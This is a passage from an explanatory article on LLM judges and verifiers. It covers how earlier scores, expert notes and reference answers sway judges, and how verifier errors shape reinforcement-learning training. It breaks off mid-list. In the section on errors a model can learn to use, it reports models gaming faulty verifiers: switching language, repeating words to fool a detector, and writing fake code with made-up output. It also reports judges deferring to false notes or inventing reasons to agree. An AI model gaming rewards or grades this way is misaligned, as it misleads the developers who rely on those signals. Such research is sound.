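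A judge that sees two solutions at a time isn't shown how many other solutions reached each answer, so a false majority can't sway it directly. This may be one reason the tournament did so much better than the vote on AIME. But the judge may still share the misconception of the model that wrote the solutions. Samples from several models are better evidence than samples from one, but only if the models make different mistakes. For example, five models trained on text from early 2023 could all give the same outdated answer, Jupiter.

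## Judges shown an earlier score or verdict

An earlier score, such as "2.5 out of 5", gives a judge a conclusion about a response without the reasons for it. A judge can check a candidate answer for errors, but it can't tell from a score whether the earlier grader found a real error, disliked the style or made a mistake, so it can only decide how far to trust the score. Earlier scores can reach a judge by accident, for example when a system asks for repeated revisions and leaves the old grades in the prompt.

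### Random scores from a supposed earlier attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how earlier scores affect judges by showing them random ones. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges marked them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The random scores were always below 4, because a text that had passed would not normally come back for revision.

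The table compares the marks judges gave when they saw the revision note, attempt number and earlier score together with the marks they gave when they saw none of these. Cohen's d is the shift in marks divided by the typical spread of a judge's marks.

| Judge | Shift in average mark | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
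| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though only barely for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. It averaged 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls to the judges, so the averages for these texts are precise, but 20 texts are a small sample of what judges grade.

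The revision wording accounts for some of the effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with the full block, which added the earlier score and the attempt number. The attempt number may have contributed to the last drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that separating its effect from that of the earlier score would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it.

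It is also unclear whether the judges adjusted their marks towards the earlier score itself. On that piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1's mark about as much as one of 3.9. Every earlier score was a failing one, so GPT-4.1 may have responded only to the fact that the text had failed before. On a summary, though, its mark rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

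Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the same summary. One instructed the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard the earlier score and other revision details.

| Prompt | Mark without the block | Mark with the block | Difference | Change in mark per extra point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
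| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1's mark no longer varied with the size of the earlier score, but it still fell by about as much as before. Step-by-step analysis made the drop larger. Both results come from one model and one text. When the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is safer.

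### Wrong labels on real messages

The warning worked better on a practical task. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 items from a system that checks marketing messages. A person had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had originally classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors when it saw no earlier label, 51 when told only that this was a revision, and 25 when it saw the wrong label. For the other 219 items, the experimenters made up wrong labels, and seeing them reduced GPT-4.1's correct answers from 167 to 150. With the warning, it got 163 right whether or not it saw the label.

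These figures show what happens when the earlier label is wrong, but a real label would often be right. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was correct on 215 of the 441 items, slightly fewer than the small model it was checking, so it was reasonable for it to give the earlier label some weight. If it had seen the small model's real labels, GPT-4.1 would have corrected 23 fewer of the small model's errors. But without labels it was also wrong on 52 items that the small model had classified correctly. If seeing the correct labels had led it to correct more than 23 of those, its overall accuracy would have risen, but the experiment did not test this.

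### Scores attached to reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) studied the effect of attaching a score to a reference answer instead of to the response being graded. They had noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt changed its scores for unrelated answers. The marked essays in the Durham study had a similar effect on the average mark.

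Li and colleagues had five judges score responses from BiGGen Bench and FLASK, two benchmarks with human scores. The judges saw either no reference answer or one worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points out of 5. When the reference was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give responses a score close to the reference's. A 5-point reference did not pull scores towards 5, and it produced the best or nearly the best agreement with the human scores. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only full-mark references.

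Following this advice still changes many scores. Compared with grading without a reference, adding a full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. It changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores on both benchmarks, while reordering the scoring guide or replacing its numerals with letters changed at most 25%.

Many of the changes were probably improvements. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK when it was given a full-mark reference. Part of the gain may have come from the fact that the scores with a reference were also the majority of three runs.

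A full-mark reference shows the judge what a response should contain, so the judge can deduct marks for whatever is missing. A 3-point reference is harder to use, because a response that differs from it could be better or worse. But Li and colleagues changed the reference's text along with its score, by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write a new answer for each lower score. A response that resembles a real 3-point answer may deserve 3 points. Attaching different scores to the same text would show how much the score itself shifts the judge's grades.

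### Judges that can check the facts

Perhaps judges rely on an earlier verdict because they have no better evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could query databases, run code, open files or search the web to check whether an AI agent had completed a task.

In their main example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the agent with a confidence of 0.99. In another run, the prompt included a false note saying that a domain expert had verified that the agent had definitely failed. The judge again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the agent, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict.

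Brown and colleagues ran four judges on about 980 tasks each, first without a note and then with one that contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. The note was true when the earlier verdict was wrong and false otherwise.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Right verdicts lost to a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Accuracy with the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
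| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

All four judges followed true notes more often than false ones, so they did not accept the notes blindly. Some of that difference may reflect task difficulty, because judges are both more often wrong and less confident on harder tasks. Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with them. Sonnet's resistance to the notes may be partly an artefact, because Sonnet had also produced the agents' work on two of the five task sets, including the largest.

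The test is harsh because a note that always contradicts a judge with 76% accuracy is right only 24% of the time. A real expert would be right far more often, so following the expert would lower the judge's accuracy less, or even raise it. But the judge had no information about how reliable the notes were, and in the database example it already had the decisive evidence.

A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared lost verdicts from a subset of the tasks with the judge's original runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 67% to 75% of the losses for the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. The smaller judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

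Both Claude judges tended to lose more verdicts when they investigated for longer, which suggests that telling them to investigate more would not solve the problem. However, the correlations were weak, and a judge might investigate for longer because the note contradicts what it has found.

### What made a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording, using Sonnet and a list of possible errors in failed work. When told that the errors were present, Sonnet reported 46% to 65% of the ones it had not reported before, compared with 22% to 24% when asked to check for them. Notes with the word "definitely" had almost three times the effect of notes with "possibly".

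The supposed source mattered too. Sonnet reported 80% of the remaining errors when the note was attributed to a domain expert and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that models give more weight to judgments attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other models. A claimed majority seems to have less influence on current judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a claim that most people preferred the worse response changed 15% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond what chance would explain, but only 1% to 6% of newer judges' verdicts.

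Judges reversed 11% of their correct verdicts, on average across judges and task sets, even after a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. Notes claiming failure misled judges more than notes claiming success on four of the five task sets.

A one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict was the most effective of four remedies tested on Sonnet. The share of right verdicts lost fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Judges checking whether documents were up to date missed errors when they relied on an incomplete record. When warned about the gaps, three of the four judges caught most of the errors they had missed, but they also raised the false alarms that the record had prevented. They seem to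 have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case.

### Human second markers

In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007), senior examiners re-marked 200 school exam scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. For each subject, the same two examiners marked some scripts with the original marks and comments visible and others with them removed.

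In Greek, which was marked out of 60, the second mark exactly matched the first on 50% of scripts when the second examiner could see the first mark and on 17% when they could not. In English, which was marked out of 40, second examiners gave on average about three marks more than the first examiners when they could not see the original marks, but only about half a mark more when they could.

Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, found the same pattern. The average difference between the original marks and the re-marks was 2.7 marks when the original marks were visible and 5.5 when they were not, according to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

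Closer agreement could mean that the first mark swayed the second examiner or, as Vidal Rodeiro points out, that the first examiner's comments drew attention to something the second would have missed. We can't tell which from agreement alone.

Ofqual therefore looked at accuracy. It had 32 examiners mark scripts from three exams, and estimated each script's true mark as the average of several blind marks. On this measure, reviewing a script with the first mark visible was slightly more accurate than a single blind re-mark, even though the blind marks had a small advantage because they were included in the averages. None of the 31 examiners who answered a questionnaire considered the single blind re-mark the best process.

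Seeing an earlier mark can make a reviewer more accurate, because the reviewer's mark then draws on two opinions. If two examiners make independent errors of about four marks, the average of their marks has a typical error of 4/√2, or 2.8. A reviewer who moves halfway towards the earlier mark would get the same improvement. However, a reviewer who has seen the first mark can't independently confirm it. The human examiners also saw the first marker's notes on the script, while the LLM judges given a bare score had no notes.

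### When an earlier verdict deserves weight

The rule for answer keys also applies to earlier verdicts. If the judge and the earlier grader make mistakes independently, the judge should defer to the earlier verdict only when the earlier grader is more likely to be right.

If the two confidences in the database example are probabilities, the note lowered the estimated chance of success from 99% to 30%. Bayes' rule supports a change that large only if the expert makes about one mistake in 230 reviews.

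An earlier verdict deserves less weight if the same model produced it from the same material, because the two graders probably make the same mistakes. It also deserves less weight if the writer has since revised the response, because the revision may have fixed the fault that lowered the score. It deserves more weight if the earlier grader ran a test or read a source that the judge can't access.

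### Scoring blind before disclosure

A judge can score the response first and see the earlier verdict afterwards. Ofqual tested a version of this with human examiners. Two examiners marked each script separately without seeing the original mark, received a list of the questions they disagreed on, and settled the differences by phone. This was the most accurate method in the study. 86% of the final marks were within two marks of the estimated true mark, compared with 74% of the original marks.

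That lead arises partly because the estimate included the same blind marks. The discussions were still useful, because examiners often found that one of them had overlooked something that deserved credit. The discussions took about six minutes per script, which many examiners thought impractical during a real exam season.

The system would save an LLM judge's blind score and reasons, then show it the earlier verdict and any reasons given for it. The judge could change its score only by citing something it had missed. Presenting the earlier verdict as a point to check should also help, because Sonnet's judgment shifted much less when it was told in a note to check for errors than when it was told there were errors.

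None of the LLM experiments above tested this order, but a second look sometimes helped in the study by Brown and colleagues, where about a third of the corrections came from a new check. In one case, an agent had wrongly claimed that a film was on a director's published list, and the website blocked the judge from opening the page. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but with a note it found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

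A judge that writes down a blind score first could still defer to the earlier score when it sees it, as the Claude judges often did after working out the right verdict. The system therefore needs to keep the blind score even if the judge later revises it. It can then average the blind and earlier scores, which are independent, or send large disagreements to a person.

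## Answer keys as the source of reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely, so a wrong grade in training changes the model, whereas a wrong grade on a benchmark only misstates how good the model is. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each reward comes from comparing a response with an answer key or running it against tests. A mistake in the key, the tests or the comparison can therefore become part of what the model learns.

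### One training step

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which the key is 79.637. They used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR method. In one step, the model writes several responses to the same question, four in this case. The verifier extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the key and issues a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

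advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows four possible answers to the sum, graded by an exact verifier and by one that accepts anything within 10% of the key.

| Final answer | Exact: reward | Exact: advantage | Within 10%: reward | Within 10%: advantage |
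|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 79.637 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 79.537 | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| −33.053 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |

The third answer has one wrong digit. Training with the exact verifier discourages this answer, while training with the tolerant one encourages it as strongly as the right answer. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

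A rule or a language model can compare a response's answer with the answer key. Rules match strings, or parse both answers as mathematics and test whether they are equal, as the open-source library Math-Verify does. Rules tend to reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while models can handle more formats but accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 competition problems in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

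This pattern has exceptions, such as a reward model for maths that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A rule's settings also affect how many right answers it accepts. In an audit of four configurations of popular maths checkers, every answer was mathematically identical to the key, but the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

### How much a key helps the verifier

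*VerifyBench* has 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response, so neither a strict nor a lenient judge has an advantage. The questions divide equally among four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text. The last column of the table shows accuracy on a separate hard set, where the judges also had the answer key.

| Judge | With the key | Without the key | Hard set |
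|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 25.6% |

Every judge except the smallest did much better with the key. Qwen3-4B with the key beat Qwen3-235B without it by almost 12 points. This result matters in training because the verifier may have to check millions of responses, and a small model is much cheaper to run. Llama 3.2 1B scored below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable verdict.

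### Responses that judges disagree about

For the hard set, 18 open-weight models wrote about 1.45 million responses, and five judges graded them. People then labeled a sample of the responses on which the judges had split three to two. Of the 1,000 responses kept, 291 were right and 709 were wrong.

They attribute this imbalance to larger models, which they observed to be more likely to accept wrong answers. At least two of the five judges must have accepted each of the 709 wrong responses, so false acceptance was common. The effect of judge size is less clear, because many of the responses came from small models that make a lot of mistakes, which would also add many wrong answers to the set. A better test would compare the false acceptance rates of large and small judges from the same family on the same responses.

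Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, found a similar imbalance when they built another benchmark, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million responses. Most of the responses that their judges disagreed about were wrong, and they too suspect that LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

Accuracy on the hard set is difficult to interpret because a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, higher than most of the judges in the table. Math-Verify, which is strict, scored 67.0% on the balanced set but 76.0% on the hard one. The five judges that selected the items were also at a disadvantage, since a three-to-two split limits their average accuracy to at most 60%. The best score on the hard set was 87.9%, achieved by both gpt-oss-120b and the largest CompassVerifier model. On the balanced set, gpt-oss-120b also led, with 95.9%.

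### When two answers count as the same

Many false rejections in *VerifyBench* occurred because a right answer was written differently from the key. Judges rejected expressions that were equal to the key but not simplified, and lists that gave the right values in another order. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of the numerical items correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations.

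More lenient matching would not always fix this, because what counts as the same answer depends on the question. If an exercise asks for the factors of x² − 1, the response "x² − 1" is equal to the key but does not answer the question. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to explain their verdicts and collected more than 30 such patterns. Several of them come in opposing pairs:

- An unsimplified formula is correct unless the question asks for simplification.
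- One value is enough if the key lists alternatives, but not if the question asks for all of them.
- A difference in units is harmless if the quantities agree after conversion, but extra decimal places do not excuse a number that rounds differently from the key.

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are different answers to a question that asks for an exact value, but either might be acceptable in an applied problem. A verifier will therefore pass wrong answers to exact questions if it always allows such approximations, and fail good answers to applied ones if it never does.

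### More accurate verifiers

Liu and colleagues trained verifiers, called CompassVerifier, on responses with known verdicts. They added different versions of the same formula to teach the verifiers to recognise equivalent answers. They also added examples based on common judging errors. The smallest verifier, with 3 billion parameters, was right on 85.0% of VerifierBench, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. Its training examples came from the same collection process as the test, which probably helped its score.

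AutoVerifier leaves the judge model unchanged and adds rules in code. Zhao and colleagues looked for recurring mistakes among 5,000 graded examples and wrote a rule for each kind that code could handle. They kept a rule only if it caused no new errors on those examples. When a rule applies to a response, it determines the verdict. Otherwise, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the response.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | Hard set | VerifierBench |
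|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| CompassVerifier 32B (2025) | 92.6% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompts (2026) | 96.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier (August 2026) | 96.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

With the benchmarks' standard prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini already matched or beat the specially trained verifier. The rules helped most on the harder items and cut calls to the judge by about a third. These percentages come from fixed sets of responses, but during training the responses change as the model learns what earns a reward.

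### Training with better and worse verifiers

*VerifyBench* tested whether accuracy on the benchmark matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with five verifiers. Their accuracies on the balanced set ranged from 61.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 94.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Training with gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B clearly improved scores on three maths tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training.

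Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base. The second column of the table shows each verifier's accuracy on the maths part of VerifierBench, and the others show the trained model's average scores on three maths tests.

| Verifier used in training | Verifier's accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | – | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
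| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.1% | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.1% | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 79.4% | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 84.1% | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

The language models all did far better as verifiers than the rule, but differed little from one another. Qwen2.5-32B was right on barely half of the benchmark's maths items, yet the model trained on its rewards came within two points of the best on every test. One likely reason is that VerifierBench consists of responses that judges find hard. Most responses in training are easier to grade, so a verifier that scores low on the benchmark can still give fairly good rewards.

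The large gap between Math-Verify and the other verifiers is unusual. In other studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, adding or substituting a model-based verifier improved on a rule-based one by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The harm from false rejections may depend heavily on how often a model writes its answers in a form the rule cannot parse.

In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 when they were correct. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. An improvement in a Qwen model on an old test is therefore weak evidence that its verifier was good. Comparing verifiers on the same model gives stronger evidence.

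### Why evenly spread errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of their content. A correct response then earns 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.20. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the difference of 0.60 matters. With an exact verifier the difference would be 1.00, so a model trained with the noisy verifier still moves in the right direction, but at roughly 60% of the speed.

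This difference is 1 − FPR − FNR, the same factor that shrinks gaps between models in the pass-rate formula. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. The speed is approximate because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the errors.

Errors concentrated on one kind of response can have a very different effect than errors spread evenly. On a hard question, a model might be right 2% of the time and give a particular near-miss answer 20% of the time. Two verifiers might both reject 5% of correct responses and accept about 12% of wrong ones. One spreads its false acceptances evenly across the wrong responses, while the other accepts 40% of the near-misses and 5% of the other wrong responses.

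| Response | Share | Even errors: expected reward | Even errors: relative to average | Concentrated errors: expected reward | Concentrated errors: relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 0.95 | +0.81 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Near-miss | 20% | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.40 | +0.26 |
| Other wrong | 78% | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

If the grader's errors are spread evenly across wrong responses, training encourages only the correct answers. If the errors are concentrated on near-misses, training also encourages those, which earn 0.40 on average while other wrong responses earn 0.05. Because near-misses are ten times as common as correct answers, they receive about three times as much encouragement in total (0.20 × 0.26 against 0.02 × 0.81).

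Both verifiers have the same error rates and pass 14% of responses, so neither measure would distinguish them. A correct answer still earns more than twice the reward of a near-miss here, and the model might eventually learn to prefer correct answers. But if the verifier accepted every near-miss, a near-miss would earn 1.00 and a correct answer 0.95, so training would favour the near-miss.

### Random errors in practice

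Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random reward errors by training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they picked groups of responses at random and reversed every test result in them. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, the model's later scores were within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached without errors. Scores were 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40% upwards.

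These results fit the calculation above. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update is 80% − 20% = 60% of the normal one. But the margin of error was wide, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. A small check on science questions, with one run per setting, also found no harm from reversing 30% of groups.

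Errors that affected single responses seemed to lower scores more than group errors did, since they change which response in a group looks best. With 10% of responses affected, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for the same rate of group errors and 0.900 for no errors. Only two runs used single-response errors.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 even though the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of passing programs, but the smaller one also accepted more failing programs. Each judge was used in only one run and graded a different model's output, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from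 false acceptances. Still, the result suggests that the tolerance for random errors may not extend to a real judge's errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with predictable errors and used them to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on the sums described earlier. Random errors and false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

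False acceptances did more lasting harm. When the verifier accepted numerically close answers, both models improved at first but leveled off well below the score they reached with an exact verifier. By about step 50 of 500, nearly all of the models' wrong answers were close enough for the verifier to accept. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from.

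Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors before training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range may have taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

They also made verifiers that accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and they stopped improving early. When it was "python", the models wrote imitation code, made up its output and lost nearly all their ability to solve the math problems. A model seems to stop improving if the rewarded habit goes with right answers, and to get worse if it goes with wrong ones.

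### Leaky tests that did little harm

A real set of tests can have persistent errors without causing these effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs. The other has about a hundred per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with each set, using five runs of 400 steps, and preregistered the main comparison.

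The model trained on the leaky tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the stricter tests, and did only 0.20 points worse on tasks kept out of training. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training, nor did it grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models, although one of those two checks could easily have missed a modest rise.

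Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that were rewarded despite failing the stricter tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests or differences in convention. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program had failed the stricter tests, so all the reward went to such programs.

One possible reason the leaks did no harm is that they differed from task to task. A wrong program that passed the tests for one task was of little use on another, whereas in the sums experiment a single habit earned rewards on every question. The models also made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught them a new trick.

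Both versions also gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out tasks from the same collection, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a quarter to a third of the gain. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, either of which might give a model more chance to find a leak that works across tasks.

### Wrong keys and repeated mistakes

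After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. This fits the three experiments above and helps explain the effect of a faulty answer key. A wrong key usually produces false rejections, but if it contains a mistake that the model often makes, it rewards that mistake every time.

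One study tested this by using the model's own wrong answers as keys. Average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In another study, the most common answer in each group served as the key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers rarely matched the wrong key. That protection can disappear as a model's answers become more alike. In a separate run with the same kind of key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

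Some LLM judges accept responses with no real content when they are given the answer key, and models have learned to exploit this during training.

Random errors can also do harm. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. False acceptances can also lower scores more than false rejections when 1 − FPR − FNR is the same. With that value at 0.3, one programming model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model.

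### Finding errors before the model does

A small sample can show where false rewards are likely. Before training, Zhang collected 16 programs per task from the model and measured the share that passed the leaky tests but failed the stricter ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false rewards during training was 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false rewards.

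The sample can miss a habit that is rare at first but becomes common once training rewards it. Egashira and colleagues found that rare habits could spread this way if they tended to accompany right answers. The check is therefore worth repeating during training on the model's newer responses, with a more reliable verifier or human graders.

Using a better verifier for part of the training can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier for one step in ten, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" took an exact verifier on every other step. In most cases the models kept the behavior that the faulty verifier rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

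## Reference answers in preference training for chat models

A verifier needs a correct answer to check responses against, but many requests to chat models have no single right answer. If someone asks how to tell a landlord about a leaking roof, a short, firm letter and a long, polite one may both be good. For such requests, developers usually have people or a judge model pick the better of two responses, then train on these preferences.

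People's preferences are also an unstable standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

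A reference answer can still help a judge choose, even though it is only one of many good responses.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first tested judges on five sets of response pairs in which people had picked the better response. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer for each request, and 11 weaker open-weight models judged every pair in both orders.

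Their main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check each response's facts against the reference, consider how closely the response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. A second prompt, RefMatch, asks only which response is more similar to the reference.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% |
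| Its own answer, with little guidance | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with little guidance | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with RefMatch | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with RefEval | 79.1% |

References from GPT-4o had little effect until the prompt explained how to use them. This may be because a chat response can often differ from the reference without being worse, so the judge needs instructions on which differences matter.

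Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B fell slightly. GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own references.

Human editing seemed to help GPT-4o more. On a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, its accuracy was 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after an expert revised 23 of them. But Shi and colleagues chose those 23 from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any changed verdict there was likely to be an improvement.

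The judges in these tests gave a verdict without reasoning first. Letting a judge reason can help more than giving it a reference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, another collection of response pairs. On its hard chat questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% unaided, 70.3% with a reference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 78.8% when it reasoned without a reference. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from references.

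### From preferences to a trained model

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure has six steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, writes a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $40.
2. The smaller model trains directly on these references, which teaches it to write similar responses. This is supervised fine-tuning.
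3. The fine-tuned model writes five responses to each instruction.
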